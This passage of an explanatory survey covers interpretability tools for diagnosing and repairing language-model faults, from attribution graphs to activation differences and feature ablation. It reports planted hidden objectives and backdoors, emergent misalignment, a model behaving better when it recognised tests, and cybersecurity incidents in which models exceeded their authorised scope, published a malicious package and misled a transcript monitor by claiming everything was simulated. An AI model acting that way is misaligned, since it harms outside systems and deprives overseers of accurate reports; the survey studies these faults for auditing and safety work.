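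The table also fits the paper's title rather badly. In two of the six models, the first step came slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes, and one of those models, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest correction rate. In five of the six models, including Pythia 6.9B, information also began moving to the final token earlier in the failures, so the model may fetch the result of the first step too soon, instead of computing it too late. But that comparison isn't quite fair either, because for wrong answers Biran and colleagues counted any change in the output as a sign that they had blocked important information.

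So back-patching shows that many of these failures can be corrected, and that the model had enough knowledge to answer. It doesn't show what went wrong in any particular case. Biran and colleagues don't propose it as a practical fix, and they expect prompting a model to reason step by step to work far better.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) provides better evidence that the middle step matters. For 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found the features in Gemma-2-2B for the intermediate place, here Texas. Doubling those features' activations made the right answer more likely and setting them to zero made it less likely, including on questions the model had got wrong. They didn't have to search hundreds of layer pairs for one that worked.

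Gemma 2 is a 2024 model, but newer transformers still have a fixed number of layers for each token, so they can fail in the same way when they answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this failure, because the result of the first lookup, "John Lennon", becomes part of the text and the second lookup can start from the first layer.

### Building an attribution graph

Patching tests a guess about where a computation happens, and an attribution graph is meant to supply such guesses. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later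 ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The model with this substitute in place, called the replacement model, is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded very easy ones.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. At each layer and position they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the substitute's. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors at their values from the original run. Each feature's direct effect on the input of a later feature is then linear, and the edge from source s to target t is:

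A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths from the source to the target. If a source feature has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target's input. The target's incoming edges add up to its total input, which must pass a threshold for the target to become active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It scores each node by its influence on the output, including influence through other nodes, and removes the weakest. In one example, a lenient setting left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and a strict one left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining features account for, was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 respectively. A researcher then groups features with similar roles into "supernodes" and labels them.

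The error terms stand for computation that the features failed to capture. They appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues studied why a model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, they couldn't find the trigger because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The error terms also guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and measured the effect on other features. The rank correlation between the influence the graph predicted and the measured effect was 0.72. The copy diverged from the original over many layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than single links.

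Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For the Dallas question, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Random disturbances would hardly ever produce that word, so this result is much better evidence than a corrected answer to an either-or question.

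### Why a model invents an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at hallucination, where a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, and it apologised instead of naming a sport. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates, so declining to answer seems to be the model's default.

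The model answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. An ordinary attribution graph would not show this suppression, because it includes only active features and the important ones here are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

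This experiment shows that the mechanism can produce an invented answer, but the researchers caused the error themselves. They also examined an error that arose naturally. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it responded that it couldn't name one with confidence.

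Several "known answer" features were active in the Karpathy case, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active in the Batson case. Suppressing these features strongly enough on the Karpathy question made the model decline to answer. The researchers' explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name is enough to switch off the model's default refusal, even though it can't recall a paper.

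The features differ between the failing and the matched prompt, and removing them removes the error, which is reasonable evidence that they are a cause of it. But this evidence concerns only one invented paper. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make the interventions much stronger than the features' natural activations, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, as one might have expected it to.

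Suppressing the "known answer" features would probably be too blunt a fix. On the Jordan question, it sometimes made the model express uncertainty about a question it could otherwise answer. A developer who suppressed these features on every question might get fewer invented papers but more needless refusals, and would have to measure both on a large set of questions to know whether the change was worthwhile.

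Newer models still invent answers, but they may do so for different reasons. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that more advanced models may track what they know in more sophisticated ways. Diagnoses can transfer poorly even between models of similar size. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) revisited a finding from GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B about the attention heads that determine whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt or recalls the fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the top-ranked heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the method picked the wrong heads, or the mechanism is spread over more heads.

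### What the graphs cost and miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that their published cases are the successes. A trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a useful explanation takes roughly four to eight hours of skilled work. That is reasonable for an important fault but far too long to repeat for every wrong answer in a test set.

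The largest gap is in how the method handles attention. It freezes the attention weights, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The fault that Goel and colleagues investigated lay in this missing part of the computation, so they had to analyse the attention scores separately.

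Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features into supernodes partly gets around this, but a researcher has to judge which features belong together.

### Faster readings and automatic labels

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, from July 2026, avoids building a graph for each prompt. For every layer ℓ, it uses one matrix:

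J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, a researcher computes:

softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning the final residual stream into logits, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The older logit lens is the same calculation without J. It assumes that all layers represent concepts the same way, so it often gives nonsense in earlier layers.

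Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also picked up signs that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. An engineer could use the lens to check quickly whether a model that gave a wrong answer had at least reached the intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues test whether a word in the list matters to the answer by swapping the strengths of two words' directions in an activation, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey still uses one matrix per layer, so an engineer can substitute it directly for the original.

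Patel and colleagues automated the labelling by having a language model describe each feature in a graph and sort the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. On the two-step questions, the method found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 cases. But those questions have a well-known structure, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture the steps researchers had found by hand.

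*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process, using neurons instead of transcoder features. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour. On one state-capital question, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65.

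They then applied the system to a real fault. When a hurried user tells Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that its advice has been ridiculous and that five pills are left over from breakfast, the model sometimes recommends taking all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of runs. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised the rate to 88%, so those neurons normally suppress harmful advice. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%.

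Arora and colleagues also checked these two groups against about 150 rewordings of the prompt, which produced harmful advice at rates from 0% to 88.5%. The influence of the "pills" group correlated with this rate at −0.70, and that of the "ridiculous" group at +0.71. This check comes closer to the fifth step than most diagnoses do, although the system had used the same rewordings to form the groups.

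The labels were less reliable than the experiments. The system labeled one group "medication safety deflection", but switching it off reduced harmful advice to 0%. It labeled another "unsafe pill advice framing", and a developer who trusted that label and switched the group off would have doubled the rate of harmful advice, from 28% to 56%.

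## Do the tools find faults that nobody has pointed out?

The wrong answers in the last section, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, were easy to notice, and people needed tools only to explain them. Finding a fault that nobody has noticed is harder, because a large model has millions of features and most of them are irrelevant to any given problem. An engineer can look at the date neurons if they suspect a problem with dates, but without a specific suspicion they don't know where to start.

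Researchers can test whether a tool helps by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Unlike with a natural fault, the researchers already know the right answer. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and those planted in one common way clearly are.

### Planting a fault and hiding the answer

Early tests on image classifiers were discouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. The highlights could show that a classifier relied on the background. But people who used the highlights to judge models failed to identify the defective ones, and mostly relied on the models' predictions instead.

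Their follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), is closer to an engineer's situation. They trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals and tested whether explanation methods would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the signal was. The methods mostly failed, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting methods also gave false alarms about models that didn't rely on the signal.

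Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image model. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. They tested 16 highlighting methods on images that contained the triggers, and the methods often failed to point them out. This test was easier than a real search, because an engineer looking for an unknown trigger has no such images.

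The best-known test on a language model is Anthropic's blind audit of March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score responses during training, and they have quirks that another model can learn to exploit. Four teams investigated the trained model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

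The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data. This access helped, but the result doesn't show which kind mattered, so it isn't clear evidence that interpretability helped. The model learned about reward models' quirks from the training data, so a team could get a long way by searching that data without looking at any activations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows the differences between the tools more clearly. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools. The agent did best with tools that use a second model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, without examining its internals. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests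 but didn't improve the agent's investigations.

Models were also easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. This matters for the next method because most of the evidence for that method comes from models trained on synthetic documents.

### Subtracting one model from another

Someone who investigates a fine-tuned model often has the original as well, and can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the same text and subtracted their activations. For the token at position j:

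δ(j) = h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)

Here h is the residual stream at the middle layer. The researchers averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five tokens.

The average difference contained a fairly readable description of the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues read it in two main ways. They used Patchscopes, the method from the two-step questions, to turn the difference into a list of likely tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference at every position while it answered an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks.

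The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. Another six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hid a word. The last had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it.

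The investigating agent, GPT-5, received the token lists and steered answers and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Competing agents received only normal answers to the same 20 requests, but some could send many more prompts of their own. Another model scored each agent's report from 1 to 5 against the true objective.

| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
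|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a large effect against a baseline that used ten times as many prompts. Using other agents and graders made little difference. The agents without internal evidence did well only on the guessing-game models, which reveal what they are doing.

However, a score of 2 is easy to get. For the false-fact models it requires only naming the topic, and for the bad-advice models it requires either naming the topic or saying that the advice is bad. The agent's published description of the cake model scored 3. It refers to technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms, so an engineer who read it would learn that the model had been trained on baking. It doesn't mention the actual fault, which was that the facts about baking were false.

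The comparison also leaves out the training data, which developers usually have for their own models. Reading a few of the synthetic documents would reveal the topic faster than analyzing activations. The method is therefore most useful to someone who has downloaded both someone else's fine-tuned model and the original, and wants to know what the fine-tuning did.

The cat model is the exception, because its internals revealed something that its training data didn't. The data contained only numbers, so an engineer could have read all of it without learning anything about cats. The activation differences gave the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the model's preference for cats without sending any prompts. A question about favourite animals might have revealed it too, but only if somebody had thought to ask. One model is a very small sample, and Minder and colleagues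 used this one because it was the only openly available model of its kind that reliably showed the preference it had learned.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can lower its prediction error by representing cakes all the time, even when it reads something else. To test this, they ran the two models side by side and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference δ̄:

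new h = P · h(original) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and δ̄ pointed along the first. If the original activation were (1, 3) and the fine-tuned one (5, 2), the new activation would be (1, 2).

This replacement increased the prediction error on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the replacement reduced the error in two of the three. The exception, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm. As a control, they used differences between randomly chosen pairs of activations, which had effects close to zero. They didn't use random directions because these may have no effect on a model, and almost anything would look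 important by comparison.

One remedy for overfitting to a narrow topic is to broaden the training data. Minder and colleagues added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning samples. Even 4,000 web samples weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average score no longer rose above 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text removed the traces but also reduced the model's acceptance of the false facts.

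The experiments diagnosed the fault first, and the fix follows from that diagnosis. But researchers on continual learning, who study how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones, were already mixing in other data for this purpose. A developer worried about overfitting could have done the same without subtracting any activations.

If mixing in a bit of web text hides the traces, the detection method works best on models trained without much care. Broad fine-tuning, such as training a model to chat, left few or no detectable traces, and more realistic training on a single professional domain left weaker ones. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for models in use. Success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would find a fault that emerged gradually from a large and varied training run.

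One result is encouraging for realistic cases. A test on five false-fact models from each of two families compared each fine-tuned model with its version from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as it had earlier. Narrow training done at the end can apparently stand out against much broader training that came before it.

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), models that had become broadly misaligned and models that had learned a preference subliminally. The comparisons, including those made with methods that work from the weights, helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions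 that neurons acquired in pretraining, so an existing description of a neuron should still be informative after fine-tuning. When they applied the comparison to models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous knowledge, most of the methods used to make the models forget seemed only to hide the knowledge. But the hidden behaviours in the audits were again planted, so the worry about narrow training applies here too.

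### Known symptoms, unknown causes

Developers' own investigations are harder to judge than planted tests, because nobody knows the right answer. They also tend to start from a symptom that somebody has already seen, so they test whether the tools can help explain a fault more than whether they can help discover one.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by reading models' outputs. They found that fine-tuning a model on something narrow and bad, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. One of the features that grew stronger was a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made a model misbehave, and steering away from it reduced the misbehaviour.

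This helps explain why training on narrow data has such broad effects. The training seems to strengthen a general character the model had already learned in pretraining, and that character then affects all its answers. Someone reading transcripts might have thought of this explanation, but couldn't have tested it from the transcripts alone.

The feature contributed less to the repair, though. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Anyone who saw the bad outputs would probably have tried that first, and the examples would have been the same if the analysis had pointed to a different feature. The feature could still be useful as an early warning during fine-tuning.

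Internal evidence had a clearer role in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. During safety tests, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well because it had noticed. More transcripts wouldn't have settled the matter, since researchers can't easily write a test that the model is certain to mistake for real use. Instead, they suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. The model's good scores were therefore partly due to its recognising the tests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named this work as one of the cases that influenced his team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn towards practical problems.

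Even this evidence needs a control. As with the date and verse neurons, the proper one is to suppress unrelated directions by the same amount.

### What did Claude Mythos 5 believe?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

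Anthropic found these incidents by searching transcripts, not by looking inside the models. It found the first three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts with a filter that needed little compute, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic still had to explain why the models had behaved this way.

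Throughout the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic more or less accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. This is the sort of case where one would expect internal evidence to be more informative than a transcript, if it ever is.

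Anthropic applied two tools to the activations. A natural language autoencoder is a network that describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Both suggested that the model had doubts it didn't write down:

- In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.
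- Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) came with an autoencoder description suggesting that it was real, although the surrounding text contained nothing of the kind.
- Of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless, 103 (4%) came with stable descriptions of it as rationalising.

These results are weak, and Anthropic treats them that way. The gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. The 19% has no matched control, so it is hard to know how often the autoencoder would describe something as real when nothing was in question. Its descriptions can also include fabrications. Anthropic also points out an innocent explanation for the descriptions of rationalising. A model that writes an argument for continuing is building a justification, so a description that mentions one may only be summarising the text.

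A similar problem affects the results for a second model, an unreleased research model that broke into a third party's system. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target wasn't real. The autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no such signal in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if these were mainly the 15 remaining responses, the same rate of about 5% would produce less than one signal on average, so finding none would mean very little.

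### The evidence from outside the model

The behavioural experiments were more informative. Anthropic took each tool result from the PyPI incident and showed it, without context, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so something in the context had stopped it from doing so.

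Researchers then replayed the transcript from chosen points with the evidence changed. Adding signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the belief that everything was simulated had been driving the action, weakening that belief should have made the action less common. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

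In another experiment, a message that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have led it to continue.

For Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, the replays separated two explanations neatly:

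| What researchers added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firmer note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading pages or data. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and more proof of that didn't change its behavior. Its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. The method resembles activation patching, but the researchers changed sentences instead of activations. This makes the results much easier to interpret, because everyone can read the changes.

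Replays also have weaknesses, because a replayed model sees its earlier bad behaviour and may simply continue it, and a simulated tool response can't perfectly match a real one. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays or internal evidence, partly because researchers have more experience with the first two. That ranking is a little surprising, given that the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July.

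Mythos 5's reasoning had also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This finding is useful for building monitors, and it required no access to activations.

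### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also tried to trace the biased reasoning to training, but found no single root cause. Mild forms of it appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes researchers examined across five models, but didn't become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites in those tasks were fake, so the excuse was true. A model trained mostly in simulations may well learn to assume it is in one whenever it isn't sure.

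The best evidence about causes comes from a training experiment. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some training tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward it for admitting failure. It now considers the removal a mistake. Researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of these tasks. They then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version with the additional tasks.

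So a plausible remedy exists, but the internal evidence did not help identify it. At least part of the improvement in the newer models also came before the diagnosis. In a similar simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Until the investigation, Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

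A second investigation allows a rough comparison with what outsiders can learn. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. For the institute's own inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what was in scope. They found that it often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

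Järviniemi and colleagues reached those conclusions through experiments on the model's behaviour and reasoning, and they are close to what Anthropic had concluded about the PyPI incident. Outsiders can also check this kind of evidence more easily than evidence from the model's activations. Anthropic released the transcript of the incident for others to analyse, but without the model's weights, outsiders can't recompute its activations or test whether the autoencoder's descriptions of them are right.

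### Why Anthropic is investing in this anyway

Despite this record, Anthropic is putting more interpretability researchers on such investigations. In December 2026 Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now gives more attention to finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and to monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

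The main argument is that written reasoning is useful evidence only while models do most of their difficult thinking in writing, and this seems to be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, investigators will have less reasoning to read and will need another way to learn what a model was considering when it acted.

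This is a reasonable argument for developing the tools, but it doesn't make their present readings more reliable. It also applies more to some behavioural methods than to others. Reading a model's reasoning becomes less useful if the model stops writing it down. But researchers don't need written reasoning to change the evidence in a transcript and count how often the model still acts, and that method produced the clearest findings about both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. Internal tools would add most when researchers can't construct the right replay. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, no edit to the text could guarantee that the model wouldn't suspect a test.

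## Can a fault be repaired by switching off the parts that cause it?

Once an investigation has narrowed a fault down to particular parts of a model, the quickest repair is to switch those parts off. *GAN Dissection* did this with 20 units of an image generator. The procedure is much the same for attention heads, neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. Choose the units, usually by ranking them by their effect on the fault and then checking what each one responds to.
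2. Replace each unit's activation with zero, or with its average over ordinary inputs.
3. Measure the fault again, on inputs that played no part in the choice.
4. Measure everything else the model is supposed to do.

Whether to set a unit to zero or to its average activation depends on the kind of unit. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so zero is its normal "off" value. A neuron may always be active and carry information only in small variations. If its activation normally stays between 4 and 6, later layers have adapted to a value of around 5. Setting it to 5 removes the information, while setting it to zero also gives those layers an input that never occurred in training.

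### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, repaired classifiers that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses. The training set of short biographies contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by predicting gender. They trained each classifier as a linear layer on the activations of a language model, using Pythia-70M for one and Gemma-2-2B for the other. They then tested both on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

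The Pythia classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

The usual remedy is to add training examples that break the link, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), for cases where nobody has such examples. It starts by estimating how much the classifier's error would change if each SAE feature were zero:

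effect ≈ −a × (average of ∂m/∂a)

Here a is the feature's activation and m is the classifier's error. The average is over ten evenly spaced values from zero towards a. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the average gradient is −0.3, switching the feature off would raise the error by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it.

This gave 67 important features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether it was related to profession. They switched off those they considered irrelevant (55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma), such as features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased data.

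All figures in the table below are percentages on the balanced test. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

| | Right profession: Pythia | Right profession: Gemma | Matches gender: Pythia | Matches gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
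| Random features off | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
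| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performed nearly as well as the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use. Retraining is also a demanding test of the repair, because every nurse in the biased data is a woman. If the remaining features had carried gender in an easily usable form, the bias would probably have come back, but it didn't.

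The result on Gemma without retraining was mediocre. The concept bottleneck, a rival method that gives the classifier only the text's similarity to a list of concepts, did much better.

Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with the missing labels. When Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced data to pick the same number of features, accuracy on the worst group was lower for Pythia and slightly higher for Gemma. But Marks and colleagues had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the problem. A developer who didn't know what the problem was might miss a subtler clue. Different people may also label features differently, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

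The random control doesn't show much about the value of that judgement either. Most SAE features are inactive on any given biography, so switching off random ones does almost nothing. Switching off the whole circuit would be a better control. In Gemma, the researchers left on only three of the circuit's 46 features, so switching off all 46 might have worked nearly as well.

SHIFT worked badly with neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned the version in which people judge neurons, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. Even switching off neurons chosen with the balanced labels worked poorly, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to identify the profession. However, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the activations, including coordinates of the residual stream. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the later finding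 by Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. SHIFT would be worth trying again with MLP neurons.

### Birds on the wrong background

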